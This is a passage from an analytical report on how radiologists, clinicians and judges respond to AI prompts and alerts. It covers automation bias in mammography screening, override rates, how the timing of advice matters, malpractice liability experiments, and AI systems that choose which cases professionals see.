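| All | 100,000 | 600 | 6 |

The risk of cancer is about 1.3 per 1,000 in mammograms the algorithm doesn't flag, compared with 6 per 1,000 overall. A radiologist who finds 70% of cancers would normally find about four in 1,000 mammograms, but the same effort would find only about one in 1,000 unflagged ones, so it makes some sense to spend less time on them.

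Real systems produce similar figures. Imaging Technology News (2025) describes a test of a commercial system on more than 30,000 examinations. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that 99.8% of the women whose three-dimensional mammograms the system classified as negative had no cancer, so about 2 per 1,000 did.

### When lost vigilance outweighs the prompts

Suppose that radiologists without software find 70% of both the flagged and the unflagged cancers. If silence lowers their detection of the 120 unflagged cancers to 39%, they miss about 37 more. If prompts raise their detection of the 480 flagged cancers to 90%, they find 96 more. The software still produces a net gain of 59 cancers, even though the loss of vigilance is severe. (The fall to 39% comes from an experiment by Taib and colleagues, described below. The rise to 90% is invented.)

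That net gain would become a net loss if the software flagged only half of the cancers, because readers would find 60 more cancers where there were prompts but miss 93 more where there were none. With these detection rates, the software has to flag about 61% of cancers to break even.

The gain also shrinks if the flagged cancers are the obvious ones. If radiologists would have found 85% of them anyway, a rise to 90% adds only 24 cancers, fewer than the 37 lost. Software that is very good at finding cancers can therefore do harm overall if radiologists would have found most of those cancers without it.

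These calculations assume that the loss of vigilance is fixed. People might relax less if the absence of a prompt were less reliable, but they would need a way to learn how reliable it is, and screening radiologists rarely find out quickly that they missed a cancer.

### A message on every mammogram, or only a warning

A designer can leave unflagged cases blank or label them as clear. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, compared the two designs with 152 people at the University of Warwick who had no medical training. Each person searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer that the researchers had added to a normal image. The researchers ran four versions as separate experiments, with different people in each.

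| Version | Message on flagged mammograms | Message on the rest | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | None | 39 |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | None | 39 |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" | 38 |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" | 36 |

The simulated software flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy mammograms. A mammogram that it didn't flag, whether shown with an all-clear or with no message, therefore still had about a 5% chance of being a cancer, compared with 10% overall. Participants knew that the software was sometimes wrong, but not how often, and they got no feedback during the main task.

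People missed more cancers when every mammogram had a message than when only the warnings appeared. The gap in misses between unflagged and flagged cancers was also larger. An explicit "Cancer Absent" seems to reassure people more than a blank space does. Version 1 had the fewest misses and no more false alarms than the others, so Patterson and Kunar recommend testing that design in clinics.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of a missing prompt, because nobody searched without software. If people missed more unflagged cancers than flagged ones, the missing prompts could have made them less careful, or the prompts could simply have helped them find the flagged cancers. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes earlier experiments by her group that included searches without software. In those experiments, people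 missed cancers more often when the software had failed to mark them than when they searched without software.

Patterson and Kunar could not explain why people in version 2 missed more of the cancers labeled "Cancer Likely" than of the cancers with no message. This result narrows the average gap for the warning-only designs, so part of their apparent advantage on that measure may be a fluke. It doesn't undermine the result for total misses, since extra misses in version 2 count against the warning-only designs.

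### What radiologists' eyes do

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten professional readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with Lunit's software, which marked suspicious regions and scored each from 10 to 100. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the software missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

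On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p-value of 0.002 for this fall, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The full study appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

The absence of a prompt may not account for all 32 points, though. On healthy mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, meaning that readers became less likely to recall these women. One explanation is that the marks often had low scores, which may have reassured readers more than alarmed them. In a case that AuntMinnie shows, the software put three marks on a healthy mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious there without AI, and only two did with it.

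Alternatively, readers may have recalled fewer women in the second round for reasons unrelated to any particular mark. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as happened here. Every reader did the unaided round first, so a comparison group that read twice without AI would have helped test this explanation.

The eye tracking suggests that readers searched a little less. On the cancers that the software missed, they made about 6% fewer fixations (pauses of the eye) per second, down from 0.47 to 0.44, while sensitivity fell by almost half. Unless those few lost fixations were the ones needed to find the cancers, readers must have looked at some of these cancers and dismissed them. Patterson and Kunar's results are consistent with this, since their participants were less willing to report a cancer when the software had given no warning. Telling people to look harder might therefore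 do little good if the lack of a warning also changes how they judge what they see.

According to Taib's team, as reported in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), readers' eye movements changed only when the software was wrong. This is puzzling, because when the software marks nothing, a reader can't tell whether it is right. The most likely reason is that the test included only six healthy mammograms that the software had correctly passed, too few to show a small change. The sources also disagree about where the length of each fixation fell from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, with the researchers' abstract reporting the drop for false alarms and AuntMinnie reporting it for missed cancers.

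A narrower search can also accompany better results. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI support, the radiologists fixed their eyes on 9.5% of the breast, down from 11.1%, and spent 5.4 seconds looking at the lesions, up from 4.4. Their accuracy, measured by the area under the curve (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), improved from 0.93 to 0.97.

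Radiologists also seem to have moved faster through cases with low scores. Gommers says in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that a low score "likely reassured" them. In one low-risk examination of a healthy woman, a radiologist's coverage dropped from 12.3% of the breast to 9.2%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

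These results conflict with Taib's less than they appear to. Gommers and colleagues averaged over all the cases, so they measured the net effect of software that was accurate enough to do better alone than the radiologists did with its help. Taib and colleagues looked separately at the cancers that the software had missed, which made up 35% of the cancers in their test, so they measured only its effect on radiologists when it missed a cancer.

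A third experiment, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had less favorable results. AI support cut the mean reading time from 21 seconds to 13 and raised specificity by 28%, but it reduced sensitivity by 7%, in a set of mammograms with far more cancers than usual. Where cancer is rare, radiologists who read faster and call more women healthy will do well on speed and specificity, and nobody will quickly notice the cancers they miss.

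### Silence before and after a judgment

In both eye-tracking studies, radiologists could see the software's output while they were still searching. A radiologist using Vara's alert can see it only after she has recorded a normal reading, so the absence of an alert comes too late to affect the search she has just finished. PRAIM isn't a pure example of this, because its software also tags mammograms as normal before the reading, and radiologists spent a median of only 16 seconds on those mammograms.

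Most of the evidence that people become less vigilant comes from cases where they see the algorithm's output before they decide. The fact-checkers who put in less effort when GPT-4o was confident could see its probability. The clinicians who missed treatments when shown an abstention notice also saw output first, though they saw a gap among other scores. The fall from 71% to 39% therefore can't be applied directly to a system that checks a finished reading.

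The timing of the advice seems to matter. In one of Kunar's (2022) experiments, 20 people each searched 1,000 mammograms with the software's marks on the image from the start, and another 1,000 on which they gave an answer before seeing any marks. They missed fewer cancers when the marks came second, with no increase in false alarms. This is encouraging, but both conditions used the software, so the experiment can't show whether people's first answers were as careful as they would have been without it.

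People may search less carefully when they know that a check will follow. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* with 52 people who were not medical experts. Each searched 100 artificial images for tiny clusters of calcium, an early sign of some breast cancers, both with and without software that marked suspicious spots on a second look. When people knew that marks would follow, their eyes covered significantly less of the image on the first look.

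But the participants did not find significantly fewer of the clusters that the software failed to mark. The parts they skipped may have rarely mattered, or the second look may have made up for the first. A difference too small to detect with 52 people could still matter across a screening program. So there is fairly good evidence that a safety net changes how laypeople search, but no clear evidence that it makes them miss more.

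American radiologists used a safety net of this kind for years. Kunar notes that US rules required them to read a mammogram alone before turning on the older detection software. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2015 study of this software, with 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 patients, that found no benefit and lower sensitivity. If radiologists had merely ignored a poor tool, sensitivity should have stayed the same. A less careful first reading would explain the drop, but so might other differences between readings with and without the software.

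In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), a missing alert did much more harm. In the experiment, 120 medical students prescribed nine lists of medicines, each with one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. The software checked each prescription after the student entered it. Students missed 49% of the dangerous prescriptions when they knew there was no checker, 8% when the checker worked, and 78% when it failed to warn them. They had been told that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always look up the medicine in a built-in reference.

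Many of the students probably had not judged whether a medicine was safe before the checker showed no alert. The list told them what to prescribe, so they could enter each medicine and wait to see if an alert appeared. A radiologist who has to record a reading first has less opportunity to rely on the software for the first pass. The faulty checker also raised a false alarm about a safe medicine on the same list, and some students may have stopped looking because they thought they had found the mistake.

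Even with such a large effect, the checker didn't need to be very good to be useful. A correct alert cut misses by 41 percentage points, and a missing alert on a dangerous prescription raised them by 29. If those effects were the same at any level of accuracy, the checker would reduce misses overall as long as it caught more than about 41% of the dangerous prescriptions.

### The missing test

Nobody appears to have measured whether an alert like Vara's makes radiologists' first readings less careful. This would be simple to test. Radiologists would read the same set of mammograms that the model rates highly suspicious, including many known cancers, with the alerts on in some sessions and off in others. They would have to know whether the alerts were on, since the effect depends on what they expect. The software would save each first reading before any alert appeared, and the researchers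 would compare how many cancers the radiologists had called normal with and without the alerts on.

High-risk cases are the right ones to use because they contain enough cancers to make the test practical, and because radiologists can't tell at the first reading which mammograms will trigger an alert. If radiologists read these cases less carefully, they would therefore probably also take less care with the cancers that the software misses, where no alert will make up for it.

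Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% would take about 350 readings of a cancer per mode, or more after allowing for differences between radiologists. In a laboratory, twenty radiologists could supply those readings by reading 18 cancers each. In routine screening, where 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, it would take nearly 60,000 women per mode. But a laboratory study could miss a safety-net effect, which might take months of ordinary use to develop.

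A modest effect would not make the alerts harmful. If radiologists in the earlier example of 600 cancers accept half of the alerts on cancers they have missed, and their first readings stay as good as before, the alerts help them find 72 more cancers. Each percentage-point drop in first-reading detection would lose 3.6 cancers, because the software doesn't flag 1.2 of them and radiologists reject the alerts on the other 2.4. First-reading detection would have to fall by 20 points, from 70% to 50%, to cancel the benefit.

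Some relevant data already exist from PRAIM, because the model also scored the mammograms in the control group. In the AI group, 56% of the examinations that the model rated highly suspicious triggered an alert after a radiologist read them as normal. The share of highly suspicious control group examinations read as normal in the usual software would be an informative comparison, although radiologists could choose their viewer, which would still complicate it.

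Penda has come closest to running the test, though in a different kind of work. Clinicians' first drafts triggered fewer red alerts over time, but only among those who could see the alerts. If there was a safety-net effect, learning outweighed it. But Penda's clinicians got frequent alerts with explanations, which gave them plenty to learn from. A radiologist who sees one alert in 165 readings has much less to learn from, and could become less vigilant without learning anything that makes up for it.

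### Keeping people careful

The simplest remedy is to have people record their own reading first. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, puts this at the top of his list in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, and Kunar's experiment supports it. It may take longer, though. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis on finding lung nodules, reviewing the software's marks after a first reading added an average of 78 seconds per scan, while showing them from the start saved 11, but neither difference was statistically significant.

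The check also has to be automatic. When Kunar let participants decide after their first answer whether to see the algorithm's marks, they asked to see them on only 34% of mammograms. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks were always on the image.

Warnings that the software is fallible have a disappointing record at reducing misses when cancer is rare. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that a mild warning made no difference. A stronger one, with an instruction to ignore the software's marks, reduced false alarms and also reduced misses when the mark was in the wrong place, in a test where a quarter of the images showed cancer and half showed a mass of some kind. When only 10% of images contained a target, which is still far more than in real screening, the strong warning reduced false alarms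 but not misses.

Designers can instead lower the threshold for a prompt so that fewer cancers go unflagged. If the software in the example flagged 90% of cancers, 60 would go unflagged, and the same loss of vigilance would cause 19 additional misses instead of 37. But the software would also flag more healthy women. Taib and colleagues warn against adding prompts, because median reading time in their study rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 with four or more.

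Planted test cases would make cancer less rare among unflagged mammograms. A screening program could mix in old mammograms with known cancers, suppress any prompt on them, and tell the radiologist afterward whether she found the cancer. No patient would be at risk, since doctors diagnosed these cancers long ago. In the example, about 450 planted cases would bring the rate among unflagged mammograms back up to 6 per 1,000 and add less than 0.5% to the reading workload.

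Kunar describes two findings that make this plausible. In a laboratory search task, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When researchers slipped a mammogram with a known cancer into ordinary clinical work, trained readers missed it 30% of the time. The second study shows that planting cases is feasible, but not that doing so regularly would keep readers vigilant. Neither study involved software that shows no prompt on some cases.

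Besides requiring extra reading, planting would make the absence of a prompt seem less reliable than it is, so radiologists might recall more healthy women. If they recalled an additional 1% of the 94,430 healthy unflagged women in the example, that would mean 944 needless recalls to recover at most 37 cancers.

A program could also have a second person check a random sample of unflagged cases. This would catch some errors, but in breast screening it would be a poor way to detect a drop in vigilance. Suppose the second reader checks 5,000 unflagged mammograms and detects 70% of the cancers in them. She would find one or two cancers that her colleagues had missed if they were still detecting 70%, and two or three if they had fallen to 39%. Those results are too close to tell apart. With 100 planted cancers, her colleagues would find about 70 before the same decline and about 39 after it.

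Random checks work much better where mistakes are common. At Penda, raters found an error in about a third of the treatments that had received a green tick, so a review of 100 such visits would find about 33 with errors, and a rise to 50 would be easy to see.

Neither kind of check on people will quickly reveal that the software has got worse. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna quoted by Hall, warns that an update to the mammography machine or the AI can change how the AI performs without even experienced radiologists noticing. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients. Radiologists could also use the results to judge how much reassurance to take from a blank screen.

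## What makes professionals overrule a prompt or give way

A discrepancy prompt always contradicts the professional who sees it, so accepting it means changing a decision she has already made. Her confidence in that decision and the work of reopening the case make her more likely to overrule the prompt. She is more likely to give way if she knows the software is accurate or if a record will show others that she disagreed. In PRAIM, radiologists accepted 48% of alerts.

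### Changing an answer already given

In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, radiologists recommended follow-up for lung nodules on CT scans, then looked at an AI program's results. Their first recommendation was wrong in 46 of 140 assessments. They changed only 12 recommendations, correcting seven mistakes and introducing one. They may have left the other 39 mistakes in place because they were committed to their first answers, but it may also be that the program's results didn't clearly indicate the right recommendation.

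Professionals sometimes change their first answers more readily. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, radiologists' diagnoses with help from the language model DeepSeek-R1 differed from their unaided ones in 25.6% of cases, and 81% of those changes were correct. Junior radiologists changed 30% of their diagnoses and senior ones 21%, perhaps because the seniors had fewer mistakes to correct.

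A professional who knows that the software is usually right may still have good reason to overrule a prompt, because prompts appear only when the two disagree. Suppose a radiologist and the software each catch 95% of cancers and correctly clear 95% of healthy patients, and their mistakes are unrelated. When she sees no cancer and the software does, the two opinions cancel out, and the chance of cancer is the same as the share of all patients who have it. If half of all patients have cancer, that chance is 50%, but if one in 100 has it, the chance is only 1%. The radiologist therefore needs to know how often past prompts were right, which can be very different from the software's overall accuracy.

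Keeping the first decision usually takes less effort than changing it, whether or not it was right. A radiologist who rejects Vara's alert can move straight on to the next examination, and a clinician at Penda who rejects one doesn't have to take back a plan the patient has already heard.

### Five years of alerts about lung clots

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied how often radiologists overrule AI in ordinary practice. They analyzed 117,063 CT scans from eight sites of an academic health system between May 2012 and August 2024. Doctors had ordered the scans because they suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs.

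The sites introduced an AI program between August 2019 and July 2022. When it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious area. Otherwise, the radiologist sees a grey indicator. The alert appears whether or not the radiologist agrees, so it isn't strictly a discrepancy prompt. But the typical radiologist had already opened the scan in 99.7% of cases when the alert arrived, so she could already be forming her own view.

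The AI's findings were available for 53,880 scans.

| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist diagnosed no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI detected a clot | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| AI detected no clot | 1.6% | 87.8% |

The average radiologist overruled 16% of the AI's positive findings and 3% of its negative ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative findings more readily. But the two kinds of disagreement were almost equally common, at roughly 940 and 850 scans. Even a radiologist who was always right would overrule a larger share of the positive findings, because clots are rare and the AI's false positives are divided by a much smaller total.

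Radiologists rejected about 30% of the algorithm's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly leveled off. They may have learned that the alerts were usually right or stopped questioning them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may encourage agreement with the alerts to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits.

None of these explanations fits easily with the number of clots diagnosed. The AI flagged about 11% of scans, so an 18-point fall in the rejection rate should have added about two diagnoses per 100 scans if nothing else had changed. Yet radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.1% of scans before they had the AI and 10.3% afterward, with no visible change in the monthly rate. The alerts or the patients may also have changed. For example, the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%.

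Individual radiologists differed widely. By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected almost no positive findings, while the one at the 95th percentile still rejected about half. Women rejected 12% on average and men 18%, and experience made no clear difference.

Some of this spread is probably due to chance. The typical radiologist read about five of these scans a month and so would get roughly seven alerts a year. If everyone had the same 16% chance of rejecting each alert, about 30% of radiologists with seven alerts would reject none of them, and 9% would reject three or more. If a hospital ranked its radiologists on one year's overrides, the differences between them would often be due to chance.

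### What the override rate can't show

If every radiologist's diagnosis was correct, the AI missed 15% of clots and raised a false alarm on 2% of scans without one. If the AI was always correct, the radiologists missed 16% of clots and diagnosed a clot on 2% of scans without one. Both sets of rates come from the same table, so only the true diagnosis could show whether the radiologists or the AI was right.

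Second scans offer limited evidence. Among patients rescanned within 30 days of a radiologist rejecting a positive finding, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot in 31% of cases and both found none in 65%. The percentages imply only about 26 such patients, and doctors may have rescanned them because their symptoms were unusual or getting worse. Clots can also form or dissolve between scans. Even when both had found a clot the first time, both found one again on only 36% of second scans.

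Two radiologists can also have the same override rate for different reasons. One measure of attention was how often a radiologist moved the cursor over the image that had triggered the alert. The quarter of radiologists who did this least (for 8% of alerts) and the quarter who did it most (for 45%) each rejected 19% of positive findings. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group bypassed the alerts, while the second examined them and found reasons to disagree.

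### When the disagreement stays on file

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a permanent record makes radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer.

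The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the others, each X-ray came with a result of "normal" or "abnormal" that the radiologists thought an AI program had produced. The researchers had chosen the results themselves and made 12 of them wrong. They told the radiologists in one session that the AI results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the results would be deleted.

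| When the AI result was wrong | No AI | Result deleted | Result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless follow-up after a false "abnormal" | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Missed cancers after a false "normal" | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

Wrong advice caused most of the harm, whether or not the algorithm's result stayed on file. Keeping the result on file raised the rate of needless follow-ups by 5.5 percentage points, which was statistically significant, and the rate of missed cancers by 6.3 points, which was not. Bernstein and colleagues assume that radiologists thought it legally safer to agree with the algorithm when the file would show any disagreement.

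This was a small pilot study, and the researchers excluded one radiologist who had partly seen through the cover story and hadn't noticed whether results were kept or deleted. The remaining five each read eight X-rays that the AI had wrongly marked "abnormal", so 5.5 points is about two readings out of 40. The radiologists also saw the AI result before answering, so they had no first decision to defend. But nobody could sue them, so the effect of a record might be larger in a hospital.

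*Radiologist burnout*, a review, reports that some hospitals keep permanent records of AI findings with the images. It also cites a survey in which 52% of breast radiologists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. But if a hospital deleted the AI's findings, it could no longer find out which overrides had been mistakes. A record might also make radiologists hesitate before rejecting correct advice.

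### What jurors make of it

Bernstein's later research suggests that radiologists are right to worry. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 laypeople acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When the description didn't mention AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. The share fell to 50% if an AI had also missed the bleeding, but rose to nearly 75% if an AI had found it.

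When the AI had also missed the bleeding, telling participants how often its negative results were wrong cut the share who sided with the patient against the radiologist from a half to a third. Bernstein thinks people otherwise tend to assume AI gets everything right. A hospital that tracks how often its prompts are wrong could therefore help its radiologists in court as well as at work.

The order of reading also affects how often people side with the patient. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second experiment, which used the same case with 282 new participants. The AI always found the bleeding and the radiologist always missed it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan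 only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result.

This is encouraging for discrepancy prompts, which also come after a first reading. But the radiologist in the experiment read the whole scan again, and jurors might be less sympathetic to a radiologist who dismissed an alert after a glance. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer and that each practice has to weigh the time against the legal risk.

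Both experiments described a missed condition, so they can't show how jurors would judge a radiologist who accepted a false alarm. If overruling a correct alert can lead to a lawsuit and accepting a wrong one usually leads to another scan, radiologists will have reason to accept alerts they don't believe. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, told Penn State that this imbalance causes patients unnecessary tests and anxiety.

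Legal pressure also depends on what the AI recommends. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. An AI had recommended a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice.

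When the AI recommended a standard dose, all three groups thought accepting it was more reasonable than rejecting it. On average, Americans rated accepting it 5.45 out of 7 and rejecting it 4.74, while the physicians gave ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, the groups rated accepting and rejecting it similarly. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had earlier found the same pattern among Americans in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*. A doctor who overrules a reminder to follow standard care is therefore probably in a weaker legal position than one who overrules an unusual suggestion.

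### Warnings to judges in China

Superiors may see a professional's disagreement with a prompt long before a jury does. Penda's managers, for example, tracked unresolved red alerts. Some Chinese courts go further and link software warnings to the authority of senior judges.

*中国法院信息化发展报告* (2017), a report on court technology in China, describes a "risk warning of trial deviation", in which software searches for similar cases and warns a judge whose ruling departs from them. The stated reason is that no judge can know enough cases to ensure similar rulings in similar cases across the country. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) draws on fieldwork and documents to describe such alerts on draft judgments. Some platforms also propose corrections, and judges must justify a departure to the court's leaders before going ahead.

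Since 2015, Chinese court leaders have had the formal power to ask for a report on any case that may conflict with an earlier decision of their own court or a higher one (Papagianneas, 2023, *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*). Rules from 2021 also let them ask a judge to reconsider a judgment, or refer the case to a meeting of judges or the court's adjudication committee.

Under reforms that began in 2014, Chinese judges are accountable for life for the quality of their cases, and the country's top judge, Zhang Jun, said in March 2026 that only judges can bear judicial responsibility (Caixin Global, 2026). A judge who is sure that a case is unusual therefore has a reason to resist the warning, but she also has to defend that choice to people who can influence her career.

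Those reforms also required court leaders to record their interventions in judges' cases. Papagianneas reports that this made leaders hesitate to intervene, although researchers found that some avoided making the record. In the X-ray experiment, by contrast, a record discouraged radiologists from disagreeing with the AI. A designer who wants professionals to feel free to overrule a prompt should therefore consider recording the pressure on them as well as their response.

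The existence of these warnings is better documented than their effects. Papagianneas studied how officials designed the systems, not how judges use them. Luo writes that the alerts discourage nuanced reasoning but gives no figures for how often judges revise a draft. Such figures would also be hard to interpret, because the software detects departures from past rulings, which aren't necessarily mistakes. Papagianneas and Junius (2023), in *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts*, add that the reforms may be meant to produce effects that critics treat as unwanted, such as discouraging judges from disagreeing with the software.

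### What a good override rate would be

If professionals could always tell right prompts from wrong ones, they would overrule exactly the wrong ones. The best override rate is therefore 16% when 84% of prompts are right, and 50% when half are right. The table shows mistakes per 100 prompts, counting both correct prompts the professional rejects and wrong ones she accepts.

| What the professional does | 84 prompts are right | 50 prompts are right |
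|---|---|---|
| Rejects 16, all of them wrong | 0 mistakes | 34 mistakes |
| Rejects 16 at random | 27 mistakes | 50 mistakes |
| Rejects none | 16 mistakes | 50 mistakes |

An override rate of 16% can be perfect or worse than never overruling, depending on which prompts are overruled. At Penda, the panel judged about 92% of red alerts sound, so an override rate near 8% would have been about right. Clinicians rejected far more, 23%, outright.

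When one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, it can make sense to accept a prompt that is probably wrong. At least 9% of the alerts in PRAIM concerned a woman with cancer, so a radiologist with perfect judgment might have overruled as many as 91%. But if missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as sending a healthy woman's mammogram to a consensus conference, a radiologist should accept any alert with more than about a 5% chance of being right (1 in 21). A radiologist who couldn't tell good alerts from bad ones should then have accepted them all, since as far as they could tell, each had at least a 9% chance of being right.

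A hospital would learn more from checking samples of accepted and rejected prompts against the eventual diagnosis than from its override rate alone. If 84% of the prompts in each sample were correct, staff would be choosing which prompts to overrule no better than at random. If nearly all of the accepted prompts were correct and few of the rejected ones were, staff would be overruling mostly incorrect prompts, even if their override rate looked high.

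## Which decisions professionals regard as their own

Radiologists make a decision whether they accept or reject a software alert, but those who accept it may feel that the software decided for them. When people call a decision theirs, they can mean at least three things: that they made the judgment, that they have to answer for it, or that they chose to take the case. A lawyer who advises her clients, is liable for the advice and chooses whom to represent owns her decisions in all three senses.

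Selective advice can separate the three. "Answers for it" in this table means the person whom a patient or employer would normally hold responsible.

| Design | Who makes the judgment | Who answers for it | What the model selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on advice | Professional, after seeing the model's view | Professional | Nothing |
| Abstention | Professional, without help on some cases | Professional | The cases where she gets help |
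| Discrepancy prompt | Professional, sometimes twice | Professional | The judgments she reconsiders |
| Allocation, case sent to the professional | Professional alone | Professional | The cases she sees |
| Allocation, case kept by the model | Model | Often unclear | The cases nobody sees |

Discrepancy prompts leave every first judgment with the professional. A radiologist using Vara's software has already recorded a reading when an alert appears, and she can keep that reading. Penda's AI Consult fits this description a little less well because it checks a visit in stages, so an alert about the patient's history can shape the clinician's first diagnosis. If an alert blocks a prescription until the physician changes it, as the strictest alerts at the Shanghai hospital did, she is accountable for a choice she could not freely make.

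With abstention, the professional still decides every case, but the model determines which cases she decides without its advice. The notice "the model defers to you" also makes it clear that the judgment is hers. With always-on advice, she never sees such a notice, and she may find it hard to say afterward how much of a decision came from her and how much from the number on the screen.

Under allocation, a professional decides every case she receives on her own, but has no say in which cases reach her. This may matter little to a screening radiologist, who has always read whatever was in her worklist. But that worklist used to include everyone who came for screening, and now a rule filters it.

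That filter can change how skilled she appears even when her skill stays the same. In the earlier example with three equally common types of case, the expert was right on 90% of the first type, 85% of the second and 55% of the third, or 76.7% overall. The 80% confidence threshold sent her the second and third types, on which she averaged 70%. The comparative rule sent her only the second, so she scored 85%. A hospital that held her to account for her error rate would therefore be judging the rule as much as her skill.

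### When a model picks the cases

The photograph-sorting experiment by Hemmer and colleagues is the most direct test of how people feel about work that a model has chosen for them. Each participant sorted 20 photographs. Two groups sorted photographs that the model had passed to them, though only one of these groups knew this. A third group sorted photographs chosen at random. The informed group also saw five photographs that the model had kept and labeled.

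Afterward, everyone rated their satisfaction with the task and their self-efficacy, meaning their confidence that they could do it well.

| | Model chose, participants knew | Model chose, participants didn't know | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| Self-efficacy (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

People were right on about 84% of the photographs the model passed to them and 67% of the random ones. The model would have been right on only 60% of those it passed to people. Dividing the work gave a combined accuracy of 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the model alone. These figures imply that in real use people would have judged only about 17% of the photographs.

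Participants were more satisfied and more confident when the model had chosen their photographs, whether or not they knew it had. The benefit must therefore have come from photographs that suited them better, not from feeling trusted by the AI. There was also no sign that people minded a machine choosing their work.

Hemmer and colleagues conclude that higher self-efficacy explains both the better performance and the greater satisfaction. Their design can't establish that self-efficacy came first, because participants rated their confidence only after classifying all 20 photographs. People who found the task easy would naturally report more confidence in their ability and more satisfaction with their performance, which was one of the three things the satisfaction questions covered. None of the questions was about responsibility.

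The participants also had little at stake. They earned $1.50 for about ten minutes' work, and no group chose its own photographs, so the experiment compared a model's choice with a random one. Hemmer and colleagues acknowledge that experts may want more control, and that people who find meaning in a task may resent a system that takes part of it away. The result also probably wouldn't hold for a rule that sends people the cases the model finds hardest. If people find those cases hard too, they could end up less confident and less satisfied than before.

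*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming (2025)*, a review of experiments on people working with AI, cites this result in arguing that systems that delegate to people should consider those people's trust, satisfaction and workload. The usual loss function in learning to defer includes none of these. A system trained with it would keep a case that a radiologist enjoys and reads almost as well as the model, and send her a tedious one that she reads slightly better.

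Letting professionals choose their own cases would restore the third kind of ownership, but it might reduce accuracy. *Task delegation from AI to humans* (Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments by Fügener and colleagues in which an AI was better at choosing what to pass to people than people were at choosing what to pass to the AI. People misjudged both their own ability and the difficulty of the task. A radiologist who kept the scans she felt sure about might therefore keep many that she should have passed to the AI.

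As a compromise, radiologists could agree on the threshold together, using measured error rates instead of their impressions of individual scans, and keep the right to open any case the model has cleared. They would then have set the rule for selecting cases, even though they would not select each case themselves.

### What clinicians said about AI Consult

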